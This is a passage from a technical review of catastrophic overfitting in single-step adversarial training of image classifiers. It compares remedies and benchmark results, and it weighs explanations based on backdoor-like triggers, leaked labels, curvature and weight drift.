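Even that comparison favours the penalty, because a checkpoint saved before the collapse comes from a network that hasn't finished training. Such checkpoints also vary a lot. The same paper elsewhere lists a best FGSM-MEP checkpoint with 30.83% clean accuracy and 18.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, for the same network, dataset and budget. The AutoAttack gain over that checkpoint is less than 4 points.

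A better comparison is with other ways of keeping the same baseline stable. The table below shows the final clean and AutoAttack accuracies for several that the 2026 paper tests. The first penalises unusually large weights. The second pushes each image's perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. The third trains the network on clean images for an epoch after it collapses, then resumes adversarial training.

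| Remedy | FGSM-RS: clean, AutoAttack | FGSM-MEP: clean, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 activation method | 73.82%, 15.82% | 64.20%, 22.40% |
| Penalty on unusual weights | 74.84%, 15.70% | 65.33%, 22.21% |
| Penalty on class-average perturbations | 73.34%, 14.76% | 59.69%, 22.19% |
| Clean training after a collapse | 73.79%, 15.11% | 58.25%, 20.15% |

With FGSM-RS, the four remedies give final accuracies within 1.1 points of one another under AutoAttack and within 1.5 points on clean images. They work in very different ways, and one is not designed to prevent the first collapse. So most of the robustness in these networks probably comes from FGSM-RS itself, once something keeps it from collapsing. With FGSM-MEP, clean accuracy varies more, but three of the four AutoAttack accuracies are almost identical.

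Changing the starting perturbation affects accuracy more than changing the method for preventing catastrophic overfitting. With the 2024 method, switching from FGSM-RS to FGSM-MEP raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.6 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.6.

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not guarantee high robustness. ZeroGrad stayed stable in all three runs but reached only 10.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, while NuAT reached 18.06% with almost the same clean accuracy. A remedy can therefore affect robustness beyond preventing the collapse, but there is little evidence that the activation loss does, because it leads the weight penalty by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

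The 2026 paper also argues that the 2024 method lowers clean accuracy and that the paper's own weight penalty does not. The measured drop is about one point with either baseline.

### Where single-step training stands

The most useful current comparison is the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026. They implemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds, without extra data. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a validation set taken from the training images.

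The benchmark does not include the activation consistency loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) adds a method called lᵖ-FGSM to the benchmark but does not include the activation loss either. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the leading methods and those most closely related to the activation loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
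|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| lᵖ-FGSM with random start and output penalty | 49.62% | 26.40% | – |
| FGSM-RS with ConvergeSmooth | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-MEP with ConvergeSmooth | 45.35% | 24.86% | 18.23% |
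| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |

At this budget, the best single-step methods nearly match multi-step training. LIET, a 2025 method designed to remove label information from the attack, is half a point behind PGD training on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet. It takes well under half as long to train as PGD on all three datasets.

The relevant PGD baseline uses weight averaging, which means the tested weights are a running average over many training steps. Pan and Yao write that they apply weight averaging to every method, but they also list PGD training without it, at 44.33% on CIFAR-10. Many single-step methods would appear to beat that version by a wide margin. Pan and Yao also helped create LIET, so an independent run of the benchmark would be useful.

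NuAT shows that good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. It is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AutoAttack accuracy is below that of plain FGSM training (16.62%), and its clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 14 points. Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are reassuring on this point, although they cover only one training budget.

Mehouachi and Jabari point out that the strongest single-step methods start the attack away from the clean image and penalise differences between the logits at its start and end. FGSM-PGI, by Jia and colleagues, uses the squared difference between the logits, and LIET uses a distance between probability distributions. The activation loss makes the same kind of comparison at a hidden layer. The basic idea was therefore well established by 2026, but the benchmark has not tested whether applying it to hidden activations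 works better.

lᵖ-FGSM itself changes the attack. With g for the gradient, it uses

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

so pixels with small gradients move less than under plain FGSM. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the formula turns into FGSM. The method chooses p for each image, with a lower value when a few pixels dominate the gradient. On its own it reached 46.77% on CIFAR-10. The higher figure in the table comes from adding a random start and an output penalty with a weight of 10.

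Mehouachi and Jabari then ran a control with the same random start and penalty but the ordinary FGSM step. Two of the three runs averaged 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. The third collapsed at epoch 37, when PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 47% to 16%. An output penalty between the start and end of the attack therefore does not always prevent collapse, even at 8/255. A similar ablation by Jia and colleagues did not collapse, but it clipped the final perturbation to the budget, whereas the control trained on larger, unclipped perturbations.

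This control would be a good setting for testing the activation loss. If adding the loss kept all the runs stable, and other seeds confirmed the result, that would be a clear reason to compare hidden activations as well as outputs. The benchmark's code is public, and one FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 takes about 32 minutes, so the experiment would be quick to set up and run.

The activation loss has not been tested at 8/255, so its rank there is a guess. At larger budgets it performed about as well as ConvergeSmooth. If that also holds at 8/255, it would reach about 45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-MEP and about 49% with FGSM-RS. Both figures are below those of the leading methods, and FGSM-RS would do better than FGSM-MEP, the reverse of their order at 16/255.

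### Larger budgets, larger images and longer training

No benchmark of this kind exists at 16/255, where the activation loss does have results. Mehouachi and Jabari report 25.89% AutoAttack accuracy and 58.43% clean accuracy for lᵖ-FGSM, and 22.50% and 52.89% for N-FGSM. In the retest, the activation loss had 22.40% AutoAttack accuracy and 64.20% clean accuracy. But Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 30 epochs, and a larger network often improves accuracy, so these figures don't establish a ranking.

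The tables also show that results can vary widely when training is close to collapse. With the same architecture and dataset, FGSM-RS at 8/255 has 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another. A single set of trained networks could hardly produce both results, so some runs must have collapsed while others did not.

The same problem affects ImageNet. Mehouachi and Jabari adapted a pre-trained ResNet-50 to attacks over 15 epochs and took their baselines from de Jorge and colleagues. At 6/255, robust accuracy under PGD-50 was 0.08% for FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM-RS, 17.12% for N-FGSM and 19.79% for lᵖ-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the opposite at 6/255, where FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting and FGSM-RS did not. One run per method is not enough to show which methods are stable at that budget.

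The main texts of the 2024 paper and its 2026 successor include no ImageNet result for the activation loss. An ImageNet test would be informative because the images are much larger and the best layer and penalty weight could change. There is no result for a transformer either, although Lin and colleagues have tested their weight perturbations on one.

Long schedules are another gap. Xie and colleagues saw FGSM-RS collapse only around epoch 180 of 200, so a method can look safe because training ended early. Zhao and colleagues follow the setup of FGSM-MEP, which Jia and colleagues trained for 110 epochs. Mehouachi and Jabari trained lᵖ-FGSM for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at both 8/255 and 16/255, and saw only the slow decline of robust overfitting. In the benchmark setup, however, lᵖ-FGSM without its random start and penalty collapsed on CIFAR-100 late in a 100-epoch run. Mehouachi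 and Jabari recommend a stronger setting for that dataset, so the method does need some tuning.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires fast adversarial training to work with fixed settings. Its method draws a random step size for each pixel and adjusts the largest allowed step during training by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the attack. The steps can be long when the gradients agree, because the loss is then nearly linear, and they shrink when the gradients disagree. The paper reports that one configuration prevented catastrophic overfitting on all its datasets and architectures, including medical images. Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim for α₃ = 200, but their published tables support it for only one architecture and two closely related datasets.

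## Competing explanations: triggers, leaked labels, curvature and weight drift

The activation consistency loss kept training stable in all six runs of the 2026 retest, but so did remedies that don't compare activations. Stable training therefore doesn't show whether the penalty blocks the cause of the collapse or only something that always accompanies it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the activation difference is a cause, mainly because enlarging it in a few channels led to a collapse. Later papers attribute the collapse to trigger-like patterns, label information, the interaction of pixels and weights, or weight drift.

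### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns that label to any image containing the trigger. Dataset owners use the same method defensively to make their data "unlearnable". They add a pattern corresponding to the true label to each image, so a network trained on the data learns the patterns and fails on clean images.

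*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* treats the collapse as a mild case of unlearnable data. Zhao et al. keep the 2024 paper's claim that attack and image have separate pathways, but not its claim that the attack always overrides the image. They also criticise that paper for not explaining why the attack's pathway forms, and propose that the perturbations for each class share a pattern, which the network overfits.

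To look for separate pathways, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and measured the Wasserstein distances between the classes' perturbation distributions. The classes were distinct at epoch 5, but at epoch 20, after the collapse, the distances were zero. They infer that the gradient now comes mainly from a pathway that ignores image content. That is plausible, but distances of exactly zero would mean that the perturbations contain no class-specific triggers. They describe these triggers as only a marginal part of the perturbations, at least with FGSM-MEP.

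A more direct test tries to remove the triggers during training. With s for the signed gradient of an image in class t, and m_t for a running average of s over that class, the extra loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{aux}} = -\lambda\,\|s-m_t\|_2$$

Lowering it pushes each perturbation away from its class average. Training then stayed stable with both FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP, on two networks and two datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.00% to 8.16% with FGSM-RS and from 1.00% to 11.39% with FGSM-MEP.

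These results are hard to interpret because the formula as written should have no effect. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so L_aux gives the weights a gradient of zero. The code presumably uses the unsigned gradient or some smooth substitute. In that case the penalty acts on input gradients, as GradAlign does, and could prevent the collapse even if triggers play no role.

The same researchers also applied a backdoor defence, training collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. When they retrained all the weights, all three runs with each baseline counted as stable, though they warn that the collapse tends to return. Cleaning an ordinary backdoored network once can be enough if the poisoned images are gone, whereas single-step training computes new perturbations for every batch. The channel that He and colleagues removed similarly grew back.

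For a lasting remedy, they penalise weights far from their layer's average. With w̄ for the mean absolute weight in a layer, the penalty is

$$\sum_{w}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w+10^{-5}}-10\right)|w-\bar w|$$

The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight that deviates from w̄ by five times w̄, 1 at ten times and 7.4 at twelve times, so the penalty is negligible for most weights and rises steeply for extreme ones. Over three runs, models trained with plain ℓ2 regularisation lost robustness late in training. Clipping weights at the same threshold helped partly, but training was unstable and could collapse again at any point. ℓ2 regularisation probably failed because it shrinks every weight by the same proportion instead of targeting outliers.

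The researchers then tried the weight penalty on unlearnable data, without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on clean images for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with a pattern added for each class.

| Training method | Pattern of 4/255 | Pattern of 6/255 | Pattern of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% |
| Adversarial training | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% |
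| Weight penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% |

The best evidence for the analogy is that a remedy for catastrophic overfitting also stops a network from learning artificial triggers. However, the researchers also found that networks can learn strong patterns without developing extreme weights, which limits the analogy because it means extreme weights are only one way to exploit a pattern.

Another measurement fits poorly with the trigger explanation. Within a class, FGSM perturbations resembled one another less than PGD perturbations did, although PGD training is the stable method. The network's predictions on FGSM examples were more alike, but almost any shortcut could produce that. The explanation still needs an experiment that extracts the triggers and uses them to cause a collapse, which the backdoor paper leaves to future work.

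If a trigger passes through a few channels, the activation loss should work at a layer where those channels respond strongly. But FGSM-MEP starts from a stored perturbation that already contains most of the last one, so a trigger that persisted between epochs would be present in both x + δ₀ and x + δ and would largely cancel in the activation difference. The loss still kept FGSM-MEP stable in all three runs of the retest, which is a problem for this explanation. Either the triggers change substantially from one epoch to the next, or the loss works in some other way.

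### Labels in the perturbation

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closer to extracting a trigger in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. They build on the self-fitting account, in which a network recovers the label from the FGSM perturbation, and ask whether this label information still works on a different image.

For each class, they computed an FGSM perturbation on a uniform grey image, which has no content, and added it to other images. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and no weight decay. The two measures appear to be how often the perturbation made its class more likely, with a chance level near 50%, and how often the network then chose that class, with a chance level near 10%.

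| Source of the pattern | Class more likely, 16/255 | Class chosen, 16/255 | Class more likely, 8/255 | Class chosen, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey image | 81.8% | 44.5% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| One test image | 73.1% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 10.1% |
| Random noise | 50.7% | 11.1% | 48.7% | 9.9% |

At 16/255, a pattern computed on a blank image often determined the network's prediction for a photograph, as a trigger would. The figures vary greatly between the five seeds, with standard deviations of 20 and 27 points for the grey image. At 8/255, the patterns hardly transferred at all, but plain FGSM training still collapses, so transferable label patterns can't be necessary for the collapse. A network might still get label information from perturbations that work only on the image they were computed for, but that is harder to describe as a common trigger.

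During training at 16/255, the first measure rose gradually and then jumped when PGD accuracy fell to about zero. The gradual rise could be an early stage of the collapse, or it could be harmless, since He and colleagues saw a similar slow climb in their random-label test.

The remedy is LIET, one of the leading methods in the FastAT Benchmark. It computes the grey-image pattern for each class and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from each training image, so the pattern's sign no longer reliably indicates the label. It then takes the FGSM step from the resulting image. LIET also smooths the labels and penalises the difference between the output probabilities for clean and attacked images.

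On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, LIET reached 25.22% under AutoAttack over three runs, while FGSM-PGI fell to 0.11%. This is further evidence that Jia and colleagues' output penalty is not enough at this budget. It does not show that removing label information caused the gap, because LIET's output penalty also uses a different reference image.

Random noise contains no label information, so the activation loss should directly suppress a label signal when δ₀ is random. It cannot remove the signal completely, because identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits, which a small activation difference could carry and later layers could amplify. The penalty would then make the shortcut harder to use but still possible, which is consistent with the collapse at α₃ = 100 and the stable run at α₃ = 200.

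*Cross-class features*, which several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks, also disappear in the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a score for how much the classes share features fell to 2.1 after the collapse, and calls this loss an underlying mechanism. But a network that relies on class-specific patterns would need shared features little, so their loss may well be a consequence rather than a cause.

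### Curvature between weights and pixels

GradAlign deals with how the input gradient changes from one image to a nearby one while the weights stay fixed. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to one weight and one pixel:

$$M_{ab}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial x_b}$$

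Entry (a, b) of M is the rate at which the loss's slope at pixel b changes as weight a changes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, M has about 34 billion entries, so computing it in full is impractical. But the difference between two weight gradients gives an estimate of the product Mδ.

A Taylor expansion shows why a large M could destabilise single-step training. Adding δ to the image changes the weight gradient by about Mδ, so with a learning rate η, the perturbation contributes −ηMδ to the next weight update. That update in turn changes the input gradient by about −ηMᵀMδ. Its effect along the perturbation is

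$$\delta\cdot(-\eta M^\top M\delta) = -\eta\,\|M\delta\|_2^2$$

The result is never positive, so the update makes the same perturbation less harmful, as adversarial training should. But the correction grows with the square of M. If M is large enough, one update can overshoot and reverse the slope along δ, so the next FGSM attack points in a quite different direction. PGD is less vulnerable to this because it computes a new gradient at each step.

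The paper proposes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It reports that the penalty prevents the collapse, makes single-step training at least as robust as multi-step training, and improves multi-step training too. We would expect the improvement to multi-step training if the cause lies in training dynamics, but it is weak evidence about the collapse itself because many smoothness penalties help multi-step (PGD) training for other reasons.

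There is better evidence that the loss surface changes before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues tracked PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradients at the random start and at the crafted perturbation. For a small step α in direction v, with g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to pixels, they derive

$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

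where the subscript keeps only the part of Hv perpendicular to g. PertAlign and the alignment measure from GradAlign both began to fall around batch 3775, but FGSM and PGD accuracy separated visibly only around batch 3825. The KL divergence between outputs reacted later than the two alignment measures.

PertAlign compares the same two images as the activation consistency loss, but nobody has published both at this resolution, and Zhao and colleagues' activation curves have only one point per epoch. The KL divergence between outputs is a late sign of catastrophic overfitting, but penalising it can still stabilise training, so the success of an activation penalty does not show that activations change first.

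Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. With backward steps, which should make an image easier to classify, accuracy was high at −2/255 but dropped sharply at −6/255. The attack behaves normally near the image, but its effect reverses farther away. A sharply curved surface and a network that infers the label from a large perturbation both produce this pattern, so the two explanations may describe the same failure.

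The activation loss limits part of the mixed Hessian. With J for the Jacobian at the penalised layer, u for the attack's step from δ₀ to δ and v for the gradient of the classification loss with respect to that layer's activations, the effect on weights in later layers is

$$M_{\mathrm{later}}\,u = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta_{\mathrm{later}}}\right)^{\!\top} J\,u$$

Keeping Ju small therefore limits the attack step's influence on the later layers' updates. This limit doesn't apply to earlier layers, because changing their weights changes J itself. By this argument alone, the first layer should be the best place for the penalty, since almost the whole network comes after it. The failure at point A counts against this argument, unless the network could satisfy the penalty there in some trivial way.

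### Weights that drift

Pan looks for the cause in the weights. Pan trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before catastrophic overfitting and the next one, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero. PGD-10 accuracy with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

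Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w,

$$w(a)=\bar w+a\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness, mostly after a = 0.6. Pan concludes that the collapse is not a move to a better training loss. The weights wander in a direction that barely affects the loss, so training has no reason to bring them back.

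That conclusion conflicts with the trigger and label accounts, in which the network collapses because a shortcut lowers its training loss. But the measurement doesn't settle the dispute. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, so on the usual definition even a perfect prediction has a loss of 1.44, compared with 2.30 for an even guess among ten classes. If Pan measured the smoothed loss, a 7.5% change near the middle of that range covers about a sixth of it, which is not negligible. The path also starts from averaged weights, which often have a lower loss than the current ones, so it can hide an improvement. Comparing the current weights just before and just after the collapse would be fairer.

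Pan's remedy also suggests that the drift has a systematic cause. It resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With plain FGSM, this reached only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than using the averaged weights without resets. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias that also shifts the average. A rewarded shortcut would produce such a bias, so random movement of the weights cannot be the full explanation for plain FGSM, the method on which Pan measured the drift.

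The reset works better with a different base method, which penalises differences between clean and attacked logits in two ways. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four stayed robust and averaged 50.45%, slightly above LIET's 49.99%. Resetting one vulnerable run at a fixed epoch, with no detector, gave 49.99%, so the benefit comes from returning to the average. Timing still matters, since in one run raising the reset threshold from 8 to 10 points cut accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94% because the later reset used an average that had already deteriorated.

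Four stable runs are too few for confidence. Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Pan warns against using the attack's starting point as a reference. If correct, this would count against the activation loss, but the warning also has less support than it first seems. The only run listed with that reference reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three runs with a strong penalty and no clean reference did fail, at 5 to 8%, so the problem may be the strength of the penalty.

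Where the weights moved is more relevant to a penalty on one layer. Eight convolutions in the last two layer groups accounted for 58% of the squared weight change across the collapse. When Pan restored the most-changed fifth of the weight tensors to their earlier values, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random selection of equal size lowered accuracy to 1.0%. Pan infers that the damage is spread across the network.

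This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found the greatest distortion in early layers, but both results could hold because the layers differ in size. The eight main convolutions in the last two groups of a ResNet-18 contain about 92% of its weights. If these are the eight that Pan identified, the other 8% of the weights account for 42% of the squared change, so they moved far more on average than the weights in the late layers. The early layers could then be the most distorted even though most of the total change is in the late layers.

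If weight drift causes the collapse, the activation loss works by constraining the weights in directions where the training loss barely constrains them. It opposes only drift that changes the chosen layer's response to the attack. A weak penalty might only delay the collapse. The threshold between α₃ = 100 and 200 fits this explanation as well as it fits the one in which training rewards a shortcut, because the penalty would have to be strong enough to outweigh the noise in training.

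### Could the failure move elsewhere?

A few sensitive channels are compatible with all four accounts. They fit triggers and leaked labels most naturally, since ten class patterns do not need many channels. Curvature does not need many either, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter made a small network highly nonlinear. Weight drift can be spread across many weights and still affect only a few channels, because a channel at point B depends on every convolution before it, and many small weight changes can add up to a large response in one channel. Pan also restored whole tensors, a crude operation that can break the match between layers even when it removes the damage.

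The accounts differ more on whether constraining one layer is a lasting solution. Under the trigger and label accounts, the network still has an incentive to use the perturbation, so it could develop a fainter signal at point B and amplify it in later layers. Under the drift account, the weights would move in whatever directions the penalty leaves free. The curvature account gives more reason to expect a lasting effect, because a small response at B limits the attack's influence on every later layer, although those layers could undo that protection if they were steep enough.

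So far the evidence for such relocation is indirect. Penalising point A did not prevent the collapse, and the shortcut returned when He and colleagues deleted a channel. But that deletion was a single intervention, whereas a penalty at B acts on every update. To test whether the activation difference slowly builds up elsewhere, a stable run would have to continue for several hundred epochs, with measurements at all five points.

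### An experiment to separate the accounts

A useful experiment would start from a checkpoint about 500 batches before a known collapse, before the warning signs appear. Pan saw the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions decline from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. One could continue training several copies from that checkpoint and record the activation difference, gradient alignment, estimates of Mδ and the unsmoothed training loss about every ten batches. If activations in a few channels changed before the gradients did, the 2024 causal claim would be much stronger. If they changed afterwards, the activation difference would look like a consequence, though still a useful one to penalise.

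Timing alone would not rule out a common cause, so some copies should also train on different attacks. To remove most of the label information, one copy could take its single step towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Given the image and the weights, that perturbation depends only on the chosen class, so it reveals only that the true label is a different one. With ten equally likely classes, this provides about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for the label itself. If this copy collapsed at about the same time as one trained on ordinary FGSM, reading labels from the perturbation could not be necessary for collapse. If it stayed stable while a matched attack that did reveal the label caused collapse, that would strongly support the leaked-label explanation.

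Other copies could keep ordinary FGSM but train on the images in a different order. If undirected drift causes the collapse, these copies should collapse at widely scattered times and in different directions. If a rewarded shortcut causes it, most of them should develop similar sensitive channels, and the unsmoothed loss should clearly fall. Adding the activation penalty at point B to half of the copies would show which of these changes it prevents and which continue while robust accuracy still looks good.
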